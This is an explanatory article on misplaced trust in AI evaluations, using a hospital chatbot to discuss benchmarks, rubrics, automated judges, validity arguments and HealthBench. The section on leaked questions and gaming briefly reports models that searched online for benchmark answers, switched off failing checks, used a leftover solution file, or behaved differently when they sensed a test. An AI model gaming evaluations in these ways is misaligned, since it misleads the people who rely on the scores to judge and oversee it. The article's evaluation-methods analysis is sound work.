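# Misplaced trust in AI evaluations used outside the cases they were built for

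## What an AI evaluation measures, and when trust in it is misplaced

An AI evaluation measures how well an AI system does something, such as answering chemistry questions or replying safely to a person in distress. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, grades the answers and reports the result, usually as a number. Companies publish these numbers when they release a model, and buyers use them to compare products. Regulators use them too. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect such tests to be central to how the European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models with systemic risk.

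The makers of an AI evaluation choose certain tasks, have certain users in mind and run the test under certain conditions. Trust in the result is misplaced when someone uses it to settle cases outside that range, or cases that need their own criteria or an expert's judgement. Eriksson and colleagues, who reviewed about 110 studies of the shortcomings of AI tests, object to the "disproportionate trust" people place in these tests.

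Suppose a hospital is considering a chatbot to answer patients' messages. The vendor reports that the chatbot scored well on a set of medical exam questions and on a general helpfulness rubric, a list of criteria for marking answers of any kind. The hospital has to decide how far these two results justify letting the chatbot write to patients.

### How a benchmark produces a score

The exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. Each item pairs an input with the answer its makers consider correct. On a multiple-choice exam, the input is a question with several options. A program sends the question to the model, reads its choice, and records 1 if the choice matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average of these marks, so a model that gets 170 of 200 questions right scores 85%.

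An average score can hide differences in how models fail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave an example in its February 2026 *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation. A group of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, averaged about 83% on each of two sets of puzzles, one about small tables of data and the other about whether a logical argument was valid. Results varied more from question to question on the table puzzles, while on the logic puzzles a model was more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. This difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on the models, because consistent failures on particular questions are easier to find and avoid than erratic ones.

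NIST also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions from which the set could have been drawn. A single percentage tends to blur the two. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed set while it remains unclear which would do better on other similar questions. Even generalized accuracy covers only similar questions, which for the hospital means more exam questions.

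### Rubrics and automated judges

Much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a good reply to a frightened patient, has no answer key that a program can check against. Evaluators write a rubric to grade tone, safety or support in distress. Each criterion states one condition that makes an answer good or bad, for instance "tells the user when to seek urgent care", and evaluators often give some criteria more weight than others. A grader applies the criteria to an answer and combines the marks. The helpfulness rubric that the vendor used has general criteria, so the grader applies the same ones to every answer.

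The grader may be a person, but increasingly it is an automated judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used one to grade the safety of health and financial advice from three leading chatbots. For each answer, the judge estimated the likelihood of harm, its severity, and the adequacy of the answer's safeguards. It then combined these estimates by a fixed rule into one score, from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions several times because early versions of the judge misread the rubric or favoured certain scores. They did not check the final scores against those of human experts, which they name as a basic limitation.

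Automated grades need checking because a judge can apply a rubric consistently and still apply it wrongly. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends comparing automated grades with human ones on a representative sample. It also warns that the decision to automate pulls evaluators towards qualities that a machine can score easily, and away from the quality they set out to measure. For example, it is much harder to judge whether a reply will calm a particular patient than whether it is polite.

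### Intended domain and validity

The intended domain of an evaluation is the set of tasks, users and conditions its makers designed and checked it for. For example, the domain of a medical exam benchmark might be multiple-choice questions in English that include all the relevant findings. The score may be an excellent guide within that domain.

In educational and psychological testing, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score. The use matters because the same marks on a mathematics test may be a sound basis for placing pupils in next year's class but a poor one for judging their teachers. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of the meaning people give to scores and the actions they take on them, not of the test itself. Applying that meaning to other groups of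 people or other settings requires evidence each time that it still holds. Messick intended this to cover ratings of performances and collected work as well as exam marks, so it also applies to rubrics.

Messick described two ways a score can lose its meaning. A test may leave out part of the construct, the attribute it is supposed to measure, or it may also measure something else, as when a science test written in difficult prose partly measures reading. Whether a test has either fault depends on how its score is interpreted. The absence of anxious patients from the exam is not a fault if the hospital takes the score to mean "knows textbook medicine", but if the hospital takes it to mean "can answer our patients", the exam has left out most of the job.

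*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this approach to machine learning. An evaluator first specifies the inference to be drawn from a score, then builds the argument that supports it. Whether a benchmark is valid therefore can't be judged without knowing how someone intends to use its scores. Evaluators often have little to start from because many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) traces this weakness to the benchmarks' documentation.

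### Trust, reliance and overtrust

The vocabulary for how people use a system predates chatbots and comes from research on autopilots, ships' navigation and factory controls. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, such as a nurse sending a reply that a chatbot drafted.

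Trust influences whether people rely on a system but does not determine it. In the account that Lee and See adopt, beliefs about a system affect trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts a machine may have no time to switch it on, and a nurse with forty messages waiting may send an AI-drafted reply she half doubts. So a survey showing that staff are suitably sceptical of a chatbot does not establish that they use it sceptically.

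Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do on the case at hand. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. As an example of the opposite failure, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how this affects the people working with the machine. The hospital's managers could commit abuse in this sense before any nurse has relied on a reply.

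Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. A hospital that bans the chatbot fails this standard on every message the chatbot would have answered well. Meeting the standard requires what Lee and See call functional specificity, which means deciding how much to trust each function of a system separately. Staff might trust the chatbot to explain how to prepare for a scan and distrust it on drug doses. One overall score doesn't help them do this because it doesn't separate the functions.

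In this chain, an evaluation is a source of beliefs. Even if the exam score is accurate and the hospital is right to believe it, the score can lead the hospital to trust the chatbot too much.

### Carrying a score to new tasks, users or conditions

Trust in an evaluation can be misplaced when someone applies its score outside the intended domain. Suppose a hospital treats a chatbot's exam score as evidence that it can handle messages from patients, and a patient writes, "Chest feels a bit odd since the new tablets, can it wait till Monday?" An exam question would have supplied the patient's age, the name of the drug, the blood pressure and a list of possible answers. Here the chatbot has to notice what is missing, ask for it, and judge whether there is time to ask, none of which the exam tested. The hospital has changed the task from choosing an answer to managing a conversation, and has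 also changed the user and the conditions.

An AI can do well at one task and badly at a closely related one. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Si and colleagues presented ChatGPT with simulated patients. ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medication in 23 of 27 trials, including 16 in which its diagnosis was correct. All 16 would have counted as successes on a benchmark of diagnosis. The sample is small and the 2024 models are long out of date, so the rate can't be applied to current chatbots. But the trials do show that a chatbot can diagnose correctly and still give unsafe treatment advice, so using a score for one to judge the other requires further evidence.

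A score can sometimes be useful outside the case the evaluation was built for. A chatbot that passed the medical exam would be a better candidate for the hospital than one that failed, since knowledge of medicine presumably helps in answering patients. The mistake is to assume, without testing, that a chatbot that passed will answer patients well. Evaluators could test this, at least in principle, by collecting real patients' messages, having the chatbot answer them, and grading the answers.

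### Applying general criteria to a case that turns on a missing fact

Grading real messages would not be enough if the criteria omitted something important. Suppose another patient asks what to take for a sore knee. The chatbot suggests ibuprofen, gives the usual dose, advises her to rest the leg and wishes her well. This answer earns nearly full marks for accuracy, clarity and courtesy on the helpfulness rubric. But the patient has chronic kidney disease, and ibuprofen can damage her kidneys further. Her message is the kind the rubric's makers had in mind, but the right answer depends on her kidney disease, which the rubric doesn't cover.

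Kempermann and colleagues measured the size of this effect by having their judge grade the same answers twice, first for a generic user and then for imaginary clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance had written the client profiles. For highly vulnerable clients, the average score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For clients of low vulnerability, it stayed level or rose, so the generic grade was, if anything, too cautious. The researchers then added up to five of the client's circumstances to the question so that the chatbots could adapt their advice. Scores for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained between the two ways of grading.

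Those questions and clients were artificial. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella repeated the comparison on real conversations, from ChatGPT histories donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their automated judge scored the answers in 5,657 health conversations, first alone and then with a profile of what the same user had revealed in earlier chats. With the profile, about one in four of the conversations first rated low-risk became high-risk. Of those first rated high-risk, only 5.6% to 9.9%, depending on the country, became low-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most. It had looked like one of the safer topics, but with the profiles the judge rated more than half of the fitness conversations high-risk in every country. Conversations about emotional wellbeing had the next-largest rise in high-risk ratings.

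Both results call for caution, though the direction of the effect is more certain than the figure of one in four. A judge may give an answer a lower score whenever an illness is mentioned, even if the illness has no bearing on the advice. Scores rose for less vulnerable clients, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. But neither study had clinicians grade the answers, and the donated conversations came from paid volunteers whose earlier chats happened to reveal something about their health.

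Trusting an exam score to show how well a chatbot converses is a different mistake from trusting a general helpfulness rubric to judge its reply to a patient with kidney disease, and the two need different repairs. Grading another thousand patient messages would expose a chatbot that is good at exams and bad at conversation. But if the same helpfulness rubric were used, the marks would still not reflect the patients' kidney disease. Fixing that requires either criteria for the particular case or a person who knows the patient. The second mistake can be described after the fact as leaving the intended domain, with patients who have kidney disease as the new users, but the hospital would have no warning beforehand because nothing in the message marks it as unusual.

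### Leaked questions and gaming

Both mistakes can occur even when the score is sound. Two other problems make the score unreliable, even for the cases the test was built to cover.

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. The model may then score higher than it would on questions it has not seen. Messick described a similar problem in testing people, where a musician does well on a sight-reading test because they already know the piece. To guard against contamination, NIST has begun testing models on data that it withholds until the test, according to PYMNTS's July 2026 news report *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

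Gaming an evaluation means scoring well without doing the task. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists models that searched for a benchmark's answers online, switched off the checks their code was failing, or found a solution file left in the test environment. It also notes that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. This is similar to a change of conditions, because the hospital's patients will give no such hint.

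A hospital that worries only about these problems may ask the vendor for a new exam with secret questions and close supervision. The score would be more accurate, but the hospital would still have no evidence of how the AI would handle the patient with the odd feeling in her chest or the one with the sore knee.

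## Stating exactly what a score supports

To decide how far the exam score justifies using the chatbot, the hospital should first write down the claim it wants the score to support. For example, it could write, "When an adult patient sends a non-urgent message, the chatbot drafts a reply that a nurse can send with little or no correction." Unlike "The chatbot is good at medicine," which is too vague to check, this claim specifies the task, the users and the conditions, so the hospital can ask what else must be true before a score of 85% supports it.

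*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) offers a quick way to check whether a score is enough to support a decision. Imagine two chatbots with identical exam results. One asks patients for facts they have left out and the other guesses, so the hospital should use only the first. If such "benchmark twins" are possible, the hospital can't decide from the score alone, and the difference between the twins shows what evidence it still needs. The paper recommends that benchmark reports state the action a score should support and estimate the cost of getting the missing evidence.

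### The steps from answers to a decision

The standard method for checking such a claim comes from educational testing. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that testers had detailed instructions for collecting each kind of evidence but little guidance on which kind to collect. Kane proposed treating the interpretation of a score as an argument. The tester spells out each inference between the score and the conclusion, lists the assumptions behind it, and looks for evidence on the weakest assumptions.

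The hospital's argument starts with the inference from the chatbot's answers to its score. This assumes that the answer key is right and that the program reads the chatbot's choices correctly, which a doctor could check by re-marking a sample. Scoring with a rubric needs more evidence. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a primer on Kane's method for medical educators, lists as evidence the wording of the items and the selection and training of the graders.

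The next inference is from the score to accuracy on other questions of the same kind, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives three conditions that are together sufficient for this inference: the test questions played no part in building the model, they are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Testers call this inference generalisation. The word can cause confusion because machine-learning researchers mostly use it for a property of the model, as *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out.

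People then infer a named ability, such as "clinical reasoning", from a chatbot's performance on exam questions. To support this inference, the hospital would have to rule out the two faults that Messick described, which here would mean that the exam leaves out part of clinical reasoning or partly measures something else. It would also want evidence that chatbots with high scores do well on other tests of clinical reasoning.

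The last inference is that a system with the named ability will succeed in its intended use. Supporting it requires tests under conditions like the hospital's, and some evidence about what happens when people act on the results. An accurate measurement can still be a poor basis for a decision. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it often gives high readings in men without cancer and leads to needless biopsies, and because treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help. It remains useful for monitoring men after treatment.

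Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, states the general rule that evidence for an interpretation of a score does not validate a use of that score. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* applies this to a test of how well people prepare a surgical robot. The evidence supports using the scores to give trainees feedback, but not yet to accredit them.

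Even good evidence for each inference in an argument may not support the conclusion. Suppose one study shows that a language model knows medicine, and another shows that nurses catch most errors in drafts from a product built on a different model. Even if both studies are sound, they don't show that nurses will catch the errors of the hospital's chatbot. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) proposes describing each study by its system, population, conditions, outcome and period, then checking that the conclusion of one matches the starting point of the next. Reynolds cites vendors who advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

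### Three questions about a claim, and the GPQA example

A buyer may not have time to work through a full argument of this kind. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), reduces the task to three questions: What exactly is someone claiming? What did they test? Do the two match?

For the third question, the brief suggests five checks:

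- whether the test covers all the relevant cases
- whether its results agree with an established standard
- whether it measures the intended ability and not something else, such as skill at taking tests
- whether the results hold in other settings
- what happens when people act on them, including whether some groups lose out

The brief works through the example of the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Question Answering benchmark (GPQA). GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly. Some AI developers have presented high scores on it as evidence of graduate-level scientific reasoning.

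The narrowest claim Salaudeen and colleagues consider is that a high-scoring model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences. They find that GPQA mostly supports this claim, since experts wrote the questions and the results carry over to other graduate-level tests. A broader claim, that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields, would need evidence from questions in other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and from questions without a list of options.

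The broadest claim is that the model has general reasoning abilities, which the brief finds largely unsupported. The missing evidence includes tests of more types of reasoning, comparison with other reasoning benchmarks, and results outside science, such as on logic puzzles or philosophical arguments. The brief calls its ratings subjective, and another reader might rate the middle claim more generously. Its verdict covers only what GPQA can support, so the model may still reason very well, but that claim would need evidence from other sources.

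The hospital may be able to avoid this last dispute, because it needs good drafts and can test those without deciding whether the chatbot "reasons". Reynolds makes a similar point about firms that test an AI tool on their own cases. Such a study may provide the evidence for the decision without the benchmark.

### What benchmark makers leave out

Comparing a claim with a test is hard if the test's makers never explained what they were measuring. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the makers of 445 language-model benchmarks had explained this. The study started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially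 changed an old one.

The reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark set out to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers drew from it. The team reviewed a random sample of 46 papers twice. Agreement between the two reviews averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so the percentages below are rough.

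About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. 43% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 38% used human exams or other existing sources. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so most gave readers no way to tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed.

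Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

1. Define what the benchmark measures, state what it leaves out, and measure any separate parts separately.
2. Measure only that. If the test demands a strict answer format, check whether models fail because of the format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range. An exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so results on it may not hold for larger numbers.
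4. When reusing older data, explain its limits and compare the new results with the old.
5. Prepare for contamination by checking for leaked questions and holding some back.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty of the scores, and compare models statistically.
7. Analyse the errors to find out whether models fail for lack of the ability or for another reason.
8. Justify the choice of tasks and scoring, and explain how they relate to real applications.

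A hospital can turn the same list into questions for a vendor. Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics word problems. They judge the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics but want a clearer explanation of how success on such problems relates to "logical reasoning". The Stanford brief found that claims based on GPQA were widened in the same way.

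The review covers conference papers, so it may miss benchmarks that AI companies publish themselves and those in specialist medical journals. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, help fill the medical gap by applying a 46-item checklist to 56 medical benchmarks. They found that 88% did not address contamination, 66% had data that were not diverse or representative enough, and 34% graded only one quality, such as accuracy. A language model proposed the ratings and three researchers corrected them. The ratings used only public documents, so some benchmark makers may have done more than they wrote down, but a buyer could not know this.

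### Comparing a benchmark's assumptions with a real setting

Better benchmarks would solve only part of the hospital's problem. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue that even a well-made medical benchmark depends on unstated assumptions about how people will use the model. They divide these into task assumptions and outcome assumptions. Task assumptions are about the conversation, for example that patients will describe their symptoms as fully as an exam question does. An evaluator can check them by comparing test questions with real conversations. Outcome assumptions are about what happens afterwards, for example that patients will take the advice. Checking them requires data on what people did and what happened to them, which conversations alone cannot provide.

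To estimate how much each type matters, Raman and colleagues reanalysed a trial of chatbots with members of the public. Accuracy at identifying medical conditions was 61 percentage points lower in the trial than on a benchmark. Replacing questions written by doctors with ones written by patients accounted for 12 points of the drop, and moving from a single message to a conversation accounted for 19. The researchers attribute the remaining 30 points to outcome assumptions, but that figure is what was left over, so it may include causes they did not consider. The calculation also covers only one trial. Still, the result suggests that about half of the drop would have remained even with a more realistic benchmark.

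Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark makers publish a BenchmarkCard, a short form that records these assumptions. The makers fill it in once, and anyone considering the model then adds a column stating whether each assumption holds in their own setting. The table below applies the card's questions to the hospital, where a nurse reads each draft before sending it.

| Question | Type of assumption | Medical exam benchmark | Does it hold at the hospital? |
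|---|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | – | Comparing models' medical knowledge | No. The hospital wants replies to patients. |
| Who wrote the examples? | Task | Medical examiners | No. Patients write the messages. |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Task | Yes | Partly. Patients leave things out or get them wrong. |
| One message or a conversation? | Task | One message | No. The chatbot may need to ask questions. |
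| Does the test treat the model's answer as the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No. A nurse decides whether to send it, and the patient decides whether to follow it. |
| What outcome does the test measure? | Outcome | Share of correct answers | No. The hospital wants patients to get the right care in time. |

A "no" in the last column means that the exam score provides no evidence either way, not that the chatbot will fail, so the hospital has to find evidence elsewhere. Raman and colleagues recommend starting with the task assumptions, because a modest sample of real messages may be enough to test them. If the chatbot does much worse on those messages, the hospital can try to improve it before paying for a study of nurses and patients. That study should focus on the outcome assumptions that existing research leaves open and that could matter most.

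One objection is that the card only records what every nurse already knows. Raman and colleagues reply that people may know that patients write differently from doctors without knowing how much it matters. In the trial they reanalysed, the change to conversation mattered more than this difference. The cards are untested, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how they would affect decisions.

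### Checking whether the test items cover the skill

A benchmark's name and description can mislead buyers about its contents, so they also need to look at the questions. Reading tens of thousands of them is impractical. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for searching them. The user describes a skill in ordinary words, and a language model writes a few sample test questions for it. The tool then searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for similar questions, and an automated judge removes those that are clearly off topic. A search takes about five seconds.

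The tool shows that benchmarks can cover some parts of a skill much better than others. When Diddee and colleagues searched for items on writing Python functions, the judge rated 87% of the results relevant. For Go, another programming language, it rated only 10% relevant. A high score for "programming" may be mostly a score for Python, so a company that writes in Go should give it less weight. The hospital could search for "replying to a patient who has not named their medication" in the same way. If it found almost nothing, it would know that the scores it had seen from those benchmarks barely covered this skill.

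BenchBrowser can also show when two tests meant to measure the same skill rank models differently. Diddee and colleagues compared the rankings of eight models on established benchmarks with their rankings on items the tool had found for the same purpose. Sometimes the two rankings were similar. For questions about the Hindu religion, however, the format mattered so much that models at the top on a multiple-choice test could fall almost to the bottom on items that asked them to complete a passage.

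Ten specialists in language processing checked the search results, making 4,260 judgements in all. Their average ratings were close to the automated judge's for most types of search, but on one set of searches the judge gave an average relevance of 0.88 and the specialists 0.58. The specialists often disagreed among themselves about whether an item was fully or partly relevant. A buyer should therefore read the items the tool returns rather than rely on the percentages. An item's relevance also doesn't show that success on it predicts success at work.

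### How much evidence is enough

These requirements may seem too strict. A test is useful only because people generalise from its items, such as an exam's 200 questions, to cases it didn't include. If the hospital insisted on a test that exactly matched its patients, nurses and messages, it could learn about the chatbot only by putting it into use.

Argument-based validity doesn't require the evidence for a score to match its new use exactly. In Kane's account, more ambitious claims need more support, but they are worth the effort because they tend to be more useful. Cook and Hatala concede that, strictly speaking, evidence applies only to the purpose, setting and group for which it was collected, but add that in practice testers routinely draw on older evidence. How much new evidence they need depends on the harm a wrong decision could do and on how far the new setting differs from the old.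 For example, *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* considers an exam with good evidence for deciding whether medical students pass a paediatrics course. That evidence would not justify using the exam to license doctors to practise independently.

The kind of evidence matters as well as the amount. Reynolds, drawing on the philosopher Nelson Goodman, points out that the same results always fit more than one generalisation. The chatbot's correct exam answers fit both "this chatbot knows how to handle medical problems" and "this chatbot handles medical problems when someone has already gathered the facts". The two descriptions differ only on cases such as the patient who doesn't name her new tablets. The hospital could not learn which description is right from another thousand exam questions, but it might from a few dozen incomplete messages.

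Sometimes the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one people started with. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* discusses ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same, and rankings also held up on several other sets of images. ImageNet scores were therefore a good guide to which model was better, though not to how often a model would make mistakes elsewhere. The hospital might hope to use its exam in the same way, to choose between chatbots, but it would have to check that the ranking holds up, since Diddee and colleagues found that rankings of language models can change with the format of the questions.

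The hospital can set a separate standard of evidence for each use. The exam score and a small trial on real messages might be enough if the chatbot drafts instructions on preparing for a scan and a nurse checks them against the hospital's own leaflet. The hospital would need far stronger evidence before letting the chatbot tell patients with chest symptoms whether they can wait until Monday without a nurse checking its answer. That evidence would have to include proof that the chatbot recognises the patients who cannot wait.

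## Choosing between general criteria, case-specific criteria and expert judgement

Once the hospital has collected real messages and the chatbot's replies, it has to decide how to judge the replies. It could apply general criteria, like those in the vendor's helpfulness rubric. It could have a doctor read each message and write case-specific criteria for it. Or it could rely on expert judgement, with a qualified person such as a senior nurse judging each reply as a whole, without a list of criteria.

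### One reply graded three ways

One patient wrote, "Chest feels a bit odd since the new tablets, can it wait till Monday?" Suppose the chatbot drafts this reply: "Sorry to hear that. New medicines often cause mild side effects that settle in a few days. If you get severe chest pain or trouble breathing, call an ambulance. Otherwise it's fine to wait until Monday."

A general rubric might give one point each for answering the question directly, using plain language, showing concern, naming symptoms that need urgent care, and asking for important missing information. The draft earns every point except the last, so it scores 80%.

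A doctor who had read the message could write criteria for it and weight them by importance:

| Criterion | Points | Does the draft meet it? | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call an ambulance for severe pain or breathlessness | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Asks which tablets the patient has started | +8 | No | 0 |
| Asks what "odd" means, such as pain, tightness or fluttering | +7 | No | 0 |
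| Says it is fine to wait without knowing either answer | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The draft gets 2 points out of a possible 25, or 8%.

Suppose a nurse reads the draft with the patient's record open. The new tablets are clarithromycin, an antibiotic, and the patient already takes citalopram, an antidepressant. Either drug can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the risk is greater when someone takes both. The nurse rejects the draft, phones the patient and arranges a heart tracing for the same day.

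The nurse's judgement of this draft matches its score on the doctor's criteria. But a draft that asked both questions, gave the ambulance advice and didn't tell the patient to wait would score 100%, and the nurse would still reject it because this patient needs a phone call today. The doctor wrote the criteria from the message alone, so the criteria could not cover a fact that was only in the record.

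General criteria take the least work of the three, because the hospital writes them once and can apply them to any reply, including replies to future messages. But they don't cover whatever is unusual about a case.

Case-specific criteria take far more work to write than general ones. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 medical cases with 30 criteria each. Physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case and its criteria, and checking took another 2 to 4. The whole set cost roughly 1.6 million yuan. A hospital that already has its patients' messages would avoid part of this work, and it could reuse the criteria to grade any chatbot's replies to those messages, but not replies to new ones. Reading a new message and writing criteria for it would probably take a doctor at least as much work as answering the patient.

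Expert judgement requires a qualified person to assess every reply, and to repeat the work whenever the chatbot changes. The expert can consider anything in the record but might not give reasons, and a second expert might reach a different verdict.

Evaluators can combine general and case-specific criteria. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, about 42% of the criteria appear in only one case, while others recur across many. Simple cases have more of the common criteria and complex cases have more of the specific ones, which is a sensible use of doctors' time.

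The choice of criteria can change how good a system looks. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) used both general and case-specific criteria to compare an AI system with a group of primary care physicians. The two tied at 91.7 on case-specific criteria for triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), but the physicians led by 90 to 75 on case-specific criteria for clinical reasoning and by 95 to 82.5 on general criteria for accuracy.

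### HealthBench and its successor

The main large-scale example of case-specific criteria is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and the model being tested writes the next reply in each. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. The median conversation has 11 criteria. Most of the patients are artificial, because a language model generated their conversations from situations that physicians had listed.

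Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an automated judge decides whether the reply meets it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the formula for one conversation:

score = points for all the criteria the reply meets ÷ sum of all the positive points

The benchmark score is the average over all conversations. The doctor's table above uses the same formula.

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) work through a case in which a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose joint won't stop bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. The reply earned 7 points for mentioning fluids. It missed 8 points because it gave no dose for the clotting treatment, and 10 because it did not say at once to call for help. It also lost 10 points under a separate criterion for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help, so its total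 was −3 out of 25, which the researchers count as zero.

The heavy penalty matters because points in HealthBench can offset one another. With a lighter penalty, a reply could make up for a missed emergency by being clear, polite and thorough. Zheng and colleagues reduce this problem by setting a minimum. A reply that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria gets no credit, and one that meets *s* criteria, where *s* is 10 or more, gets (*s* − 9)/21. A reply that meets 15 criteria therefore scores 29% instead of 50%. Under this rule, the scores of 11 leading models fell from 40–52% to 18–33%. But every criterion in this benchmark counts equally, so a reply can still pass the minimum while leaving out what the patient most needs to know.

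HealthBench also has 34 shared criteria, which OpenAI calls consensus criteria because several physicians validated them. They cover critical behaviour such as sending emergencies to hospital, and 3,671 of the conversations include at least one. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results on 3,474 conversations. Of the 41,180 criteria, 35,028 (85%) each applied to only one conversation. The shared criteria show whether a model repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, while the case-specific ones show whether it gave a particular user the right information.

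*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that the physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria did not explain how they weighted them or link the criteria to medical evidence. GAPS generates its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, which makes them easier to trace, but a guideline may not cover a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses or drugs.

OpenAI announced a successor, HealthBench Professional, on 22 April 2026 (Optometry Times, 2026). It consists of 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their work. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the benchmark's criteria as case-specific and its scores as adjusted for length, since the length of a reply can influence automated grading. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when run in the company's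 product for clinicians, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it.

In Zheng and colleagues' study, physicians wrote replies to 285 cases, and other physicians graded the replies against the case-specific criteria. The replies met only 34% of the criteria on average. The AI's replies earned more of the listed points, but the physicians' low score is harder to interpret. Either these physicians left out much that matters, or the lists contained more than a good reply needs. An evaluator could find out by asking a third group of physicians which replies they would be content to send.

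HealthBench Professional would not settle the matter for the hospital in any case, because its users are clinicians and the hospital's are patients.

### How a vague criterion hides a choice

A criterion such as "asks which tablets the patient has started" leaves little room for interpretation. General criteria have to fit many cases, so they often use broader words such as "safe", "appropriate" or "supportive". Whoever applies the criteria then has to decide what those words mean.

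In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several legitimate meanings and a language model settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally choose. They distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, among other things, whereas "tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no exact height at which it begins to apply.

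OpenAI's proposed rubric for detecting political bias in ChatGPT has an automated judge look for faults such as expressing a political opinion, covering one side more than the other or invalidating the user's viewpoint. The rubric is detailed, but it relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which political traditions understand differently. Suppose a reply about a new tax gives three paragraphs to the view most economists hold and one to the minority view. The reply is biased if appropriate coverage means equal space, but it may be fair if it means space in proportion to expert support. The judge has to use one of these meanings, and a reader who sees only the bias score cannot tell which.

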